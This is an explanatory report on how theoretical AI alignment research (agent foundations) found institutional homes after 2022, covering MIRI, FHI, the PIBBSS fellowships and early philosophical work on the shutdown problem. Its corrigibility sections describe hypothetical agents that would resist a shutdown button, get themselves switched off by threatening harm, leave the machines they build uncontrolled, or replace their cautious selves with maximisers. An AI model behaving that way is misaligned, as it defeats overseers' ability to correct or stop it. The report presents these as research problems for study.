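# New institutional homes for theoretical alignment research after 2022

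## The questions, and what an academic sponsor does for them

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of how idealised goal-directed reasoners should make decisions and reason about themselves, how they can model a world that contains them, and when they would accept correction. It draws on mathematical logic, probability, decision theory and theoretical computer science. Most people who work on it expect AI systems to eventually exceed human abilities, and want to know beforehand what a trustworthy system would look like. The name comes from a research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the open problems. MIRI gave the agenda its present title in July 2016 to distinguish it from another agenda.

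Soares and Fallenstein argued for theory by comparison with chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a position does not determine the next move. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible continuations. No machine can search the whole tree, but a programmer needs the idea to explain why a given shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal for reasoning in general. They worked only on "uncrowded" problems and left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because an active community already studied it. The academic neglect of agent foundations is therefore partly a result of how its founders chose their questions.

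### Five problems

Embedded agency is the problem of how an agent can reason about a world it is part of. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the problem through two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only on the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of it in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a full model of it in her head, and her own decision is a fact about the world that she might work out before she has decided.

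There is good theory for Alexei. AIXI, a mathematical model that Marcus Hutter published in 2000, considers every computable environment and weights each one by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits, so simpler environments count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. Demski and Garrabrant had no comparable theory for Emmy.

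An agent can make a worse choice because it knows its own program. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows that its program searches for a proof that taking the five yields more than taking the ten, takes the five if it finds one, and otherwise takes the ten. If there is a proof of the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0", the agent finds it and takes the five. The first half of the sentence is then true, and so is the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. The agent can therefore prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. So the proof does exist, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the five. Giving the agent some doubt about its own hardware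 often doesn't prevent this, because the same proof can still work within the cases where nothing has malfunctioned.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from known facts, whereas ordinary probability theory deals only with uncertainty about the facts themselves. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box with one chute going in and two coming out, and inside it a Rube Goldberg machine that sends a ball to one exit or the other. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box can assign probabilities to the exits. Someone who knows exactly how the machine is built, but cannot trace that many steps, is also unsure. Standard theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs. One remedy is to spread probability over descriptions of the world that look consistent so far, and to drop each one when a contradiction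 turns up. Choosing the starting probabilities is hard. Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive set in 2013, and in the same year Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computation can approximate it.

An agent that can build a more capable agent, or turn itself into one, needs a reason to trust its successor. It cannot work out the successor's every move in advance, because then the successor would be no cleverer than it is. Engineers might use present methods to verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement; Soares and Fallenstein contrast this with verifying an artificial general that runs a whole war. The agent needs a general argument, and the obvious one is "it reasons as I do, and I reason soundly, so it reasons soundly". An agent that relies on formal proof cannot use this argument. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong consistent system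 cannot prove its own consistency, and one that assumes its own soundness becomes inconsistent.

A card game illustrates updateless decision-making. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob's own payoff rewards honesty. If Alice draws low and shows the card, Bob says zero and she loses nothing. But Bob understands Alice well, so if she is the sort of player who shows low cards, he infers that a hidden card is high and says one, and she loses a dollar. This policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents each time. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does what its earlier self would have committed it to do before it saw the card, so Alice hides the low card and pays the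 25 cents. The theory needs an earlier self who could foresee every situation. Emmy had no such earlier self, so the problem of embedded agency remains.

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to let its overseers correct it or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. The usual toy example is an agent with a shutdown button. Its designers want to give it preferences that make it shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it an incentive to prevent or cause the press. Most goals give the agent an incentive to prevent the press, since it achieves little once it is switched off. Penalizing the agent for deceiving its operators does not remove this incentive, because it rewards the agent for finding conduct that the designers' definition of deception fails to cover. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had no satisfactory formal account of corrigibility, and philosophers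 began to work seriously on the shutdown case only in 2023.

### The homes before 2022

MIRI made these questions its main work from 2013, but from 2017 it prioritised a separate, more engineering-heavy programme. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, housed some of the work alongside much other research. Discussion took place largely online, on LessWrong and later on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for research. An earlier site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, had opened to foster collaboration among alignment researchers, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The same few people moved between these places. Stuart Armstrong, for example, was a researcher at FHI, a research associate of MIRI and a co-author of its 2015 paper on corrigibility.

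MIRI retreated in steps. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant unpublished research, begun in 2017, that tried to base AI on something other than the gradient-based training of present machine learning. A smaller effort continued on the five problems above, which his judgment did not cover. That effort included what MIRI considered its most interesting public work of the year: Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses may all be false. But one of Soares's reasons, that the work was moving too slowly for the time available, also applied to the five problems.

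MIRI (2024) reports that the organisation's alignment research shrank from late 2020 and that it began to turn to public awareness and governance in 2023. In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had set up and "sponsored" the team (MIRI's word). The announcement praised what the team had produced, but the arrangement ended because the two sponsors had changed their estimate of how much time remained and had grown steadily more pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. The leadership considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, with its own restricted funds, but decided against it.

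Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024, two months before the team left. FHI attributes the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty, which froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* reports a complaint from FHI's side that getting one small grant paid into its account took 308 emails after the funder and the university had both approved it. Oxford's statement, which a commenter reproduced in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, mentions a "difficult decision" but gives no reason, so the public explanation comes almost entirely from FHI. FHI conceded in its final report, quoted in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, that it had invested too little in university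 politics.

### Five tests of sponsorship

These questions had some academic support before 2022. Oxford had housed work on some of them for nineteen years, and logicians had been assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences since Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964. Whether this counts as sponsorship depends on what a sponsor is supposed to do. This report uses its own checklist, which no university or funder has adopted. A question does well on it if it has a senior author, students, positions that outlast a grant, a peer-reviewed venue, and funding from outside the group that first raised it.

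A senior author already has a reputation that does not depend on the question. Colleagues will read about an odd problem from a professor they know for other work, and the professor's reputation can survive if the work fails. Hutter, at the Australian National University, is the clearest case before 2022. Embedded agency departs from his AIXI model, and he has since worked on embeddedness himself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth and Hutter start from AIXI's treatment of its own policy as fixed, unaffected by anything that happens in its world. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had examined agents inside their environments in papers of 2011 and 2012, which Bill Hibbard reviews in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University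 of California, Berkeley, in 2016. His group's "off-switch game" of 2017 analyses when a machine that is unsure what a person wants will let that person turn it off. This bears directly on corrigibility, but much less on the other four problems. MIRI's own agenda had less support from academics. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists six supporting papers; Soares is an author of all six, and Armstrong is the only author on the list who worked at a university.

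Students carry a question into the next generation, and the length of their support matters a good deal. A three-month stipend pays for someone to read the literature and write up a first idea, but the researcher then needs another grant, and nobody has a duty to read the second draft. A doctorate lasts three years or more, long enough for one approach to fail and for the student to find another. The supervisor reads the drafts, outside examiners have to accept the thesis, and the supervisor's letter helps the graduate get a post where they may take students of their own. Hutter supervised Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, finished in 2016, and Demski and Garrabrant refer their readers to Leike's work for the conditions under which AIXI provably acts well. Other researchers taught themselves. *My research agenda in agent foundations*, written by a researcher who has been independent since the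 beginning of 2022, compares the stage and scope of the work to the start of a PhD and takes care not to suggest that its author belongs to a larger organisation.

Problems of this kind take a long time to solve, so researchers need posts that outlast a grant. Soares and Fallenstein asked in 2014 how to define the task of learning from observation for an agent that its own environment computes, and five years later Demski and Garrabrant still listed the question as open. Someone who must look for a salary every year will tend to pick questions that fit into a year. The search also takes time from research. Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month, and that MIRI's deliberations, followed by applications for grants and jobs, had used up much of his research time that year. FHI's end shows that a university affiliation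 is not enough by itself, since the faculty could let its staff's contracts lapse.

Peer review obliges people with no stake in a question to check the proofs, and it produces a publication that a hiring committee will recognise. Forum comments come faster, but from readers who already care about the question. Much of MIRI's output before 2022 reached neither reviewers nor forum readers, because MIRI kept most of its research private by default. Its best-known public result, logical induction (2016), is an algorithm that prices unproved mathematical statements so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from them at bounded risk. Two years after the result went online, *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy concerning projects on AI risks?* criticised its absence from peer-reviewed journals. No journal had published it, but a shorter version had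 appeared in 2017 in the reviewed proceedings of TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge.

Some of the work also appeared in journals. The *Journal of Philosophy* accepted "Cheating Death in Damascus", in which Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein defend functional decision theory. It is related to the updateless theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were fixing the output of every copy of its own reasoning. The *Journal of Applied Logics* published work by Kosoy and Alex Appel on estimating the answers to hard computations. But reviewed papers were few and scattered across philosophy, logic and computer science, so no single community of referees came to know the subject.

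Funding from outside the founding circle protects a research question if people inside that circle change their minds. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation close to the effective altruism movement. This was roughly two thirds of the support MIRI reported for the year, and most of the rest that it itemised by name came from another funder concerned with the same risks. Russell's centre, the strongest university exception, also began with an Open Philanthropy grant, of about $5.5 million.

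Before making its first major grant to MIRI, of $500,000 in 2016, Open Philanthropy found the work so difficult to evaluate that it sent papers to outside experts. According to Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), twelve people took part, eight of them external. MIRI (2016) describes the eight as seven computer science professors and a graduate student. This may be the closest look that academics took at the agenda in those years, and it did not persuade them. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) records that advisers thought the agenda had limited potential to reduce risk compared with other research, and agreed that it was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Laboratories have since built their strongest systems with deep learning, so the objection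 is stronger now. Demski and Garrabrant's later defence of idealised models partly answers it. They argue that studying a model nobody could run can help a theorist understand something that will also occur in the systems people do run. That is plausible for a problem like the shutdown button, which does not depend on how engineers built the agent, but harder to assess for the other problems.

Open Philanthropy made another grant in 2017, of $3.75 million over three years. Among its main reasons, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* lists first a very positive review of logical induction by one machine learning researcher. The critic who had asked about journals objected to this grant too, because it was more than double a European Research Council starting grant and the foundation had publicly justified it with a short note and an anonymous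 expert's opinion.

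## The PIBBSS fellowships, 2022 to 2024

Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded PIBBSS in 2021 to bring people from other fields into research on AI risk. The name stood for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, and the organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence. Neuroscientists, ecologists, economists and philosophers already study systems that behave intelligently, such as brains, ant colonies and markets, and the founders expected some of that knowledge to apply to AI. PIBBSS was interested in theories of agency from the beginning, though it never worked only on agent foundations. Its summer fellowship funded a few researchers' first attempts at one of the five problems.

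### How the fellowship works

The fellowship pairs a researcher from another field with a mentor who works on AI alignment, and the two work on a project for about three months. Most fellows have a doctorate or are well into one. PIBBSS pays them, introduces them to the main arguments about AI risk in a reading group, and brings the cohort together at retreats.

In its retrospective on the first year, PIBBSS reports 121 applicants for 2022. About 60 did a trial task, about 40 had an interview, and 20 became fellows, supported by 14 mentors. Roughly five came from philosophy, four from physics and the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology; the rest were economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Six of the 20 had almost no previous contact with alignment, and only four had followed its technical discussions. Each fellow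 received $3,000 a month. The program included two retreats, one outside Oxford and one near Prague, and fellows could also use a shared office in Prague.

The organisers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress, but too little of it was in a form others could read by the end of the summer. They suspected that academic incentives were partly responsible. Fellows tended to aim for papers, which take longer than forum posts, and PIBBSS listed this among the programme's shortcomings because it delayed discussion of the ideas. The complaint is reasonable for a twelve-week programme, but fellows who want university posts need papers.

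The second fellowship had more structure. *Retrospective*, by Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, describes a 2023 cohort of 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Each fellow wrote reports at the start, middle and end, setting out the project's goal and plan, how the result might reduce risk, and how the project might fail. Fellows worked remotely for the first half of the summer and then spent six weeks together in Prague. A closing symposium drew about 170 visitors. A handful of fellows worked without a mentor, which the organisers allowed only if they found the proposal exciting and the applicant had shown an ability to work independently. Fellows had about three more years of research experience on average than the first cohort, and the typical fellow was finishing a doctorate or had recently finished one.

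In 2024 the fellowship moved to the offices of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) in London, where fellows could work for the whole three months. PIBBSS hired Clem von Stengel to direct the programme, and it lists 12 projects for that year. In its retrospective on the year, PIBBSS says that a tight budget forced it to drop the closing retreat, and that it had underestimated the value of a proper ending.

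### What the fellows worked on

The counts below are this report's own, based on the short project descriptions that PIBBSS published. A project counts as agent foundations if it aims at a general theory of what an agent is, or of how an idealised agent decides, changes itself or models its world. It counts as work on present-day models if it studies language models, neural networks or the methods used to train them. Everything else goes under "other". Each fellow counts once, so a project shared by two fellows counts twice. PIBBSS did not publish a project list for 2022, so the first row gives PIBBSS's own rough estimates, which use slightly different categories.

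| Year | Fellows | Agent foundations | Present-day models | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (PIBBSS's estimate) | 20 | about 5 | about 7 | about 8 |
| 2023 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 2024 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

The seven in 2023 included Martín Soto and Cecilia Wood, whose projects are described below. Aysja Johnson worked on abstraction, Brady Pelkey on causal accounts of agency, and Tom Ringstrom on a mathematical model of deception. George Deane and Giles Howdle studied systems that represent themselves as having intentions. The two in 2024 were Magdalena Wache, who worked on causality, and Mateusz Bagiński, who worked on the concepts behind goal-directed thought.

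Some of these assignments are debatable. Guillaume Corlouer in 2023 and Yevgeny Liokumovich in 2024 studied the mathematics of learning rather than any particular model. If both were moved to "other", the share for present-day models would still rise a lot, from 5 of 18 in 2023 to 7 of 12 in 2024. A stricter rule would shrink the agent foundations category further, since only Soto and Wood worked directly on one of the five problems in 2023. With cohorts this small, a few admissions decisions could explain much of the change, but PIBBSS also reported that the 2024 projects engaged more with present machine learning systems.

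Poor results in theory do not seem to be the cause. After the first summer, PIBBSS concluded that projects on agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds had progressed most consistently, although only about half of them gained momentum. Projects that tried to apply ideas from other sciences to machine learning struggled most. A decision theorist and a researcher in agent foundations already share most of their vocabulary, whereas an evolutionary biologist who wants to explain how a neural network trains must first work out which parts of the analogy hold. PIBBSS's reservation about the theoretical projects was that they reduce risk only indirectly, by helping people predict how AI systems will behave or specify how they should.

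### Deciding before doing the mathematics

Soto's project concerned a harder version of updateless decision-making. In the card game described earlier, Alice hides a low card because she acts as she would have committed to act before the draw. Suppose the card is high if some distant digit of pi is even, and low if it is odd. Alice calculates the digit and learns that the card is low. The digit could never have been even, so in one sense she has no other possible outcome to consider. But before the calculation she thought even and odd equally likely, and given that uncertainty, hiding a low card was the better policy. A logically updateless agent hides the card because it follows the policy it would have chosen before calculating the digit.

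It is hard to specify when an agent should commit to a policy. The agent must first do some calculation to work out what its policies lead to, but each calculation removes some of the uncertainty that made the commitment worthwhile. According to Ammann and Nešić, Soto looked for an algorithm with several informally defined desirable properties and tried to map which of them are mathematically possible and which conflict. The algorithm he found had many of the properties but lacked some important ones.

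*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) explains why it is difficult for an agent to use the information that helps it while ignoring the information that weakens its position. The agent needs a procedure to decide which is which. If the procedure depends on all the information, the agent loses the advantage of not knowing, and if it doesn't depend on the information, the agent is updateless and gets no benefit from what it has learned.

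This becomes dangerous when several such agents bargain. Each can gain by committing to a tough demand before thinking about the others, so all have a reason to commit early and in ignorance. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to avoid such a race. Soto is less confident, because the agents may start from very different assumptions and commit before further thought has brought those assumptions closer. He accepts that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that only wants to do as well as possible according to its starting beliefs. But he thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they never correct a bad starting belief and they coordinate badly.

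A simpler agent would be updateless about what it observes but use everything it calculates. It would lose money in the pi version of the card game, but it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how often real bargaining resembles the pi game and whether other agents show the same restraint. Soto published a second post, *The lattice of partial updatelessness*, in February 2024, two days after the first.

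Soto's mentor was Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*. PIBBSS later quoted Demski in a funding request as giving a 20% chance that Soto "will clearly surpass everyone else in AI alignment before we all die". This praise comes from a collaborator and was used to attract donors. Soto's results are mostly negative, which is useful because people in the field had often treated updatelessness as the obvious goal. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski has since studied several versions of updateless decision theory by asking which of an agent's properties persist when it can change itself.

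### Would a cautious agent stay cautious?

Wood's project also began from agents' ability to modify themselves. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a fixed utility function. Much work in agent foundations starts from this result. Wood looked at agents that can change their utility function or how they make decisions and found, according to Ammann and Nešić, that they form a broader class than von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework covers. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, had already studied agents that can rewrite their own goals or behaviour. Marcus Hutter co-wrote the paper, so a senior academic had worked on this question before PIBBSS existed.

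Wood then applied the framework to agents that optimise less aggressively, such as the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at MIRI. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. A maximiser picks the plan with the highest expected utility. A quantiliser set to the top tenth ranks the plans the same way but picks at random from the top 100. No plan is then more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be by the person, so the expected harm is at most ten times what the person would cause. A maximiser has no such limit, because it always picks the top-ranked plan, even if that plan has a terrible side effect that its utility function leaves out.

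Suppose that one of the 1,000 plans is to build a maximiser with the same utility function. The quantiliser would rank this plan very highly, so it may well be among the best 100. If it is, the quantiliser has a 1% chance of picking it at each decision. If the plan stays available, there is about a 63% chance that the quantiliser will have replaced itself after 100 decisions. Its caution limits the harm from any single choice but doesn't give it a reason to remain cautious.

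Wood asked which forms of mild optimisation a self-modifying agent would preserve. This is close to the earlier problem of whether an agent can trust its successor, but here the designers want the successor to inherit a restraint as well as sound reasoning. The question also bears on corrigibility, because an agent that accepts correction is of little use if it can build one that doesn't. The published project description covers the question and the broader framework but includes no findings on which agents would preserve the restraint.

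### Causes at several levels at once

Wache's 2024 project produced the most finished piece of theory. Researchers usually model causation as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and use a rule called d-separation to work out from the arrows which variables are independent. The rule fails when some variables are exact functions of others, as happens whenever a graph describes one thing at two levels of detail.

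Let X be the list of the energies of all the particles in a gas, Y their average (which fixes the temperature), and Z the reading of a slightly unreliable thermometer. Once the average is known, the full list gives no more information about the reading, so X and Z are independent given Y. The full list also determines the average, so Y and Z are independent given X. In a causal graph, these two facts would imply that Z is independent of both X and Y. But the thermometer does respond to temperature, so no causal graph can represent all the facts correctly.

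*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) replaces the graph with a list of independent sources of randomness, called factors. Every variable is a function of the factors. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

Two coin flips show how this differs from ordinary independence. Let X and Y be separate flips, each 0 or 1, and let Z be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. If Y is fair, Z is 1 half the time whatever X shows, so X and Z are independent. Now bias Y so that it comes up 1 with probability 0.6. When X is 0, Z is 1 with probability 0.6; when X is 1, Z is 1 with probability 0.4. X now carries information about Z. Their independence was an accident of the fair coin, and the histories show why: X depends on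 the first flip and Z depends on both. X and Y have separate histories, and they stay independent however anyone biases the coins. (Garrabrant and colleagues use nearly the same example but bias X instead of Y. This is a slip, since X and Z remain independent as long as Y is fair.)

Conditioning on an event can link factors that were separate. If we learn that the two coins match, the first coin determines the second. The history of a variable given an event is therefore the smallest set of factors that fixes the variable's value within the event and, as an added requirement, that the event does not link to the remaining factors. Given that the coins match, the history of X contains both flips.

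The main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent given a third if and only if they are independent given the third under every assignment of probabilities that keeps the factors independent. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a stronger version, in which it is enough to check every assignment within some small region. This is enough because independence is a polynomial equation in the probabilities, and a polynomial that equals zero throughout a region equals zero everywhere. So a coincidence like that of the fair coin can hold when the probability of heads is exactly one half, but it fails when that probability changes slightly. For variables that form a causal graph, the new criterion agrees with d-separation.

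The result bears on embedded agency because an agent inside its world also has two descriptions, one as a chooser with goals and the other as a collection of particles or a running program. A theory of how the agent's goals cause its actions has to relate the two descriptions, which causal graphs do badly. The paper presents this application as a hope. The theory covers only finite sets of possibilities, and the theorem doesn't specify which factors to choose. Any probability distribution has a trivial model with a single factor, in which nothing of interest is independent of anything else.

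The underlying idea came from outside the fellowship. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Scott Garrabrant developed the original framework and the first proof while at MIRI, and Matthias Mayer contributed the present formalism and a more elegant proof. Wache clarified the relation to causal graphs, connected the work to the existing literature, developed examples, formalised proofs and wrote most of the paper. Two of the six authors, Leon Lang and Holger Dell, worked at universities. A three-month fellowship can evidently do a good job of turning a theory like this one, which only a small circle understood, into a paper that a statistician could read.

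### What came of it

Nearly all the evidence about outcomes comes from PIBBSS or from the people it surveyed. Eight of the ten mentors who answered in 2022 thought the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. In 2024, six of eight rated their project's outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher. An unnamed mentor from 2023 reported learning two theorems that an unnamed fellow had proved. The first is that a weak form of reflective stability is equivalent to dynamic consistency. An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to replace its own way of deciding, and dynamically consistent if it still wants to carry out a plan when the time comes. Economists have studied dynamic consistency for decades, so if the proof is right, alignment researchers could use their results.

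Former PIBBSS fellows have joined the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI, and some have taught university courses on AI safety. In a retrospective, PIBBSS says that Agustín Martínez Suñé, whose 2024 project combined automated planning with language models, received a postdoctoral offer as a direct result of the fellowship, though in the appendix it describes the offer as informal.

Liokumovich is the most interesting case for academic sponsorship because he was already an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto. His project was in singular learning theory, which studies models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. The theory's founder, Sumio Watanabe, derived a formula for the free energy, a measure of how badly a model explains *n* data points, averaged over its parameter settings. The formula is *nL* + λ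 log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n*, plus a remainder that does not grow with *n*. Here *L* is the average loss at the best parameter setting, λ acts as an effective number of parameters, and *m* corrects for the shape of the set of best settings. Liokumovich worked on the remainder and extended the Jeffreys prior to these models. This prior is a standard way to choose starting probabilities that does not depend on how one labels the parameters.

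In its funding request, PIBBSS says Liokumovich planned to direct his students towards the subject. The retrospective written after the fellowship is less definite and mentions "potentially supervising future PhD students in AI safety". Any students he does supervise will learn about singular learning theory, which concerns how neural networks learn and has little bearing on how an agent should make decisions or accept correction. PIBBSS also did not create the secure academic positions its fellows held. Toronto had hired Liokumovich as a geometer, and Gabriel Weil, a 2023 fellow who wrote on liability for AI catastrophes, was already a law professor.

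Two papers that began as fellowship projects appeared at peer-reviewed conferences in 2024, one on how agents learn social norms and one on curiosity in reinforcement learning. Neither is about agent foundations. PIBBSS helped organise an invitation-only workshop on agent foundations in October 2023, and several former fellows were invited. The workshop gave researchers in the subject a place to meet, but it was not a substitute for independent peer review.

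### Affiliates, money and the turn to experiments

By the end of its first summer, PIBBSS thought three months might be too short. Its 2022 retrospective suggested a programme of six months or more for people who could already work independently. PIBBSS started this programme in January 2024, calling the participants affiliates, and was supporting six by the time of its funding request. They included Fernando Rosas, a lecturer at the University of Sussex with more than 125 papers on complex systems, and Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who studied how transformers, the networks behind language models, represent beliefs. Shai later founded a research organisation, Simplex.

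PIBBSS estimated that $30,000 would pay for one more fellow for three months and $50,000 for an affiliate for six. At the affiliate rate, three years of support, the length of a short doctorate, would cost about $300,000. PIBBSS could not promise support for that long. In its request on the donation platform Manifund, it set out three budgets: $1.2 million for a year with ten fellows, $3 million for eighteen months with twenty, and $5.1 million for two years with twenty fellows each summer. Gavin Leech, who donated and had once helped with admissions, remarked that PIBBSS usually had less than a year's money although its strategy was long-term.

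PIBBSS widened the range of people working on alignment much more than the range of people funding it. For 2023, Austin Chen of Manifund identified grants of $240,000 from Open Philanthropy and $186,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder concerned with risks from AI. In 2024 the fellowship's funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Cooperative AI Fund and the Foresight Institute. None of these funders is a university or a state research council.

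Ryan Kidd, who helped run MATS, a larger programme that trains alignment researchers, and had money from Manifund to give away, added $25,000 in September 2024. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd (2024) argues that PIBBSS mainly supports basic research with a low chance of success, and that such research could be critical if alignment turns out harder than he expects or if there is more time than he expects. MATS and the AI companies already covered the more practical work, so he saw a place for a programme that took unusual risks. He also thought the field lacked people who connect theory with experiment. He wrote that such people take one to two years to develop, and that the ten-week MATS programme was too short for them. The PIBBSS fellowship is hardly longer, so this argument applies much better to the affiliates.

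Kidd said he had not examined how PIBBSS chose its applicants and did not know how to evaluate speculative basic research, so he preferred to rely on experts, including those at PIBBSS. A funder of the theory thus depended on its supporters to judge its quality, much as Open Philanthropy had depended on a single favourable review of logical induction. Kidd gave only the minimum that the project needed to receive funds, partly to leave other donors time to consider it. He worried most that PIBBSS might move away from strange ideas and towards mainstream interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. He thought this would make fundraising easier but would be a mistake.

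PIBBSS had been changing direction since the second half of 2023. In its funding request, it agreed with MIRI and other theorists that safety will require new concepts, but disagreed with them about the value of experiments. It wanted theories that researchers could test on present-day models and then extend to others. The argument for this is strong, because a theorist without experiments can spend years on an idea without knowing whether it leads anywhere, whereas a wrong prediction about a real network shows up quickly. PIBBSS was equally critical of experimenters. It complained that they chased benchmark scores and that interpretability researchers labeled parts of a network without trying hard enough to prove the labels wrong.

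The five problems do not all fit this approach. A theory of how networks represent beliefs makes predictions that researchers can test quickly. Soto's dilemma would hold for any updateless agent, and no measurement of a language model could refute it. A programme that prefers ideas with quick tests will therefore choose fewer projects like his, even if nobody decides against them. The drop from seven such projects to two is consistent with this. PIBBSS promised a better balance between technical and theoretical work in later cohorts before funders had confirmed the money for 2025.

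## Philosophers take up the shutdown problem, from 2023

In 2023, academic philosophers began working on one of the five problems, the shutdown problem, which is the simplest test of corrigibility. Three MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong had posed it in a 2015 workshop paper.

### The button in 2015

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets five requirements for the agent's utility function. The agent should shut down when its shutdown button is pressed, have no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed, and have no incentive to cause it to be pressed. Any machine or program the agent builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

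The obvious design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a fixed utility for shutting down if somebody does. If the fixed utility is too low, the agent will try to stop people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent will try to get itself shut down, and if it cannot reach the button, it might do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

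Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, adjusts the payoff automatically. When someone presses the button, the agent receives its utility for shutting down plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Here *a* is the agent's first action, U_N is its normal utility and U_S is its utility for shutting down. With this correction, the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't sacrifice any utility to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down on request, because by then its actions can't change the correction.

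But the agent has no incentive to ensure that the things it builds shut down. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery and could, with slight extra effort, make the machines stop when someone presses the button. If the machines keep running after the button is pressed, the agent's utility for shutting down is lower, but the correction rises by the same amount. The agent loses nothing by leaving the machines uncontrolled, so it doesn't make the extra effort.

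It also has a reason to press its own button after bad luck. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Its normal utility given no press is then 10, and the correction gives it the same amount when the arm presses the button, so it expects 10 either way and builds the arm. In a richer setting, such an agent might threaten damage whenever it is disappointed, so that people shut it down.

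Soares and colleagues thought a different treatment of counterfactuals might fix the coin case. The machinery looked harder to fix, since the compensation that causes the trouble also makes the method work. They knew of no design that met all five requirements, and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

### A fellowship for philosophers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, paid about a dozen philosophers to work on AI safety for seven months in 2023. *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* describes the programme as open to doctoral students, postdocs and professors. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000 for the programme, a workshop and competition prizes. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* dates the award to February 2023.

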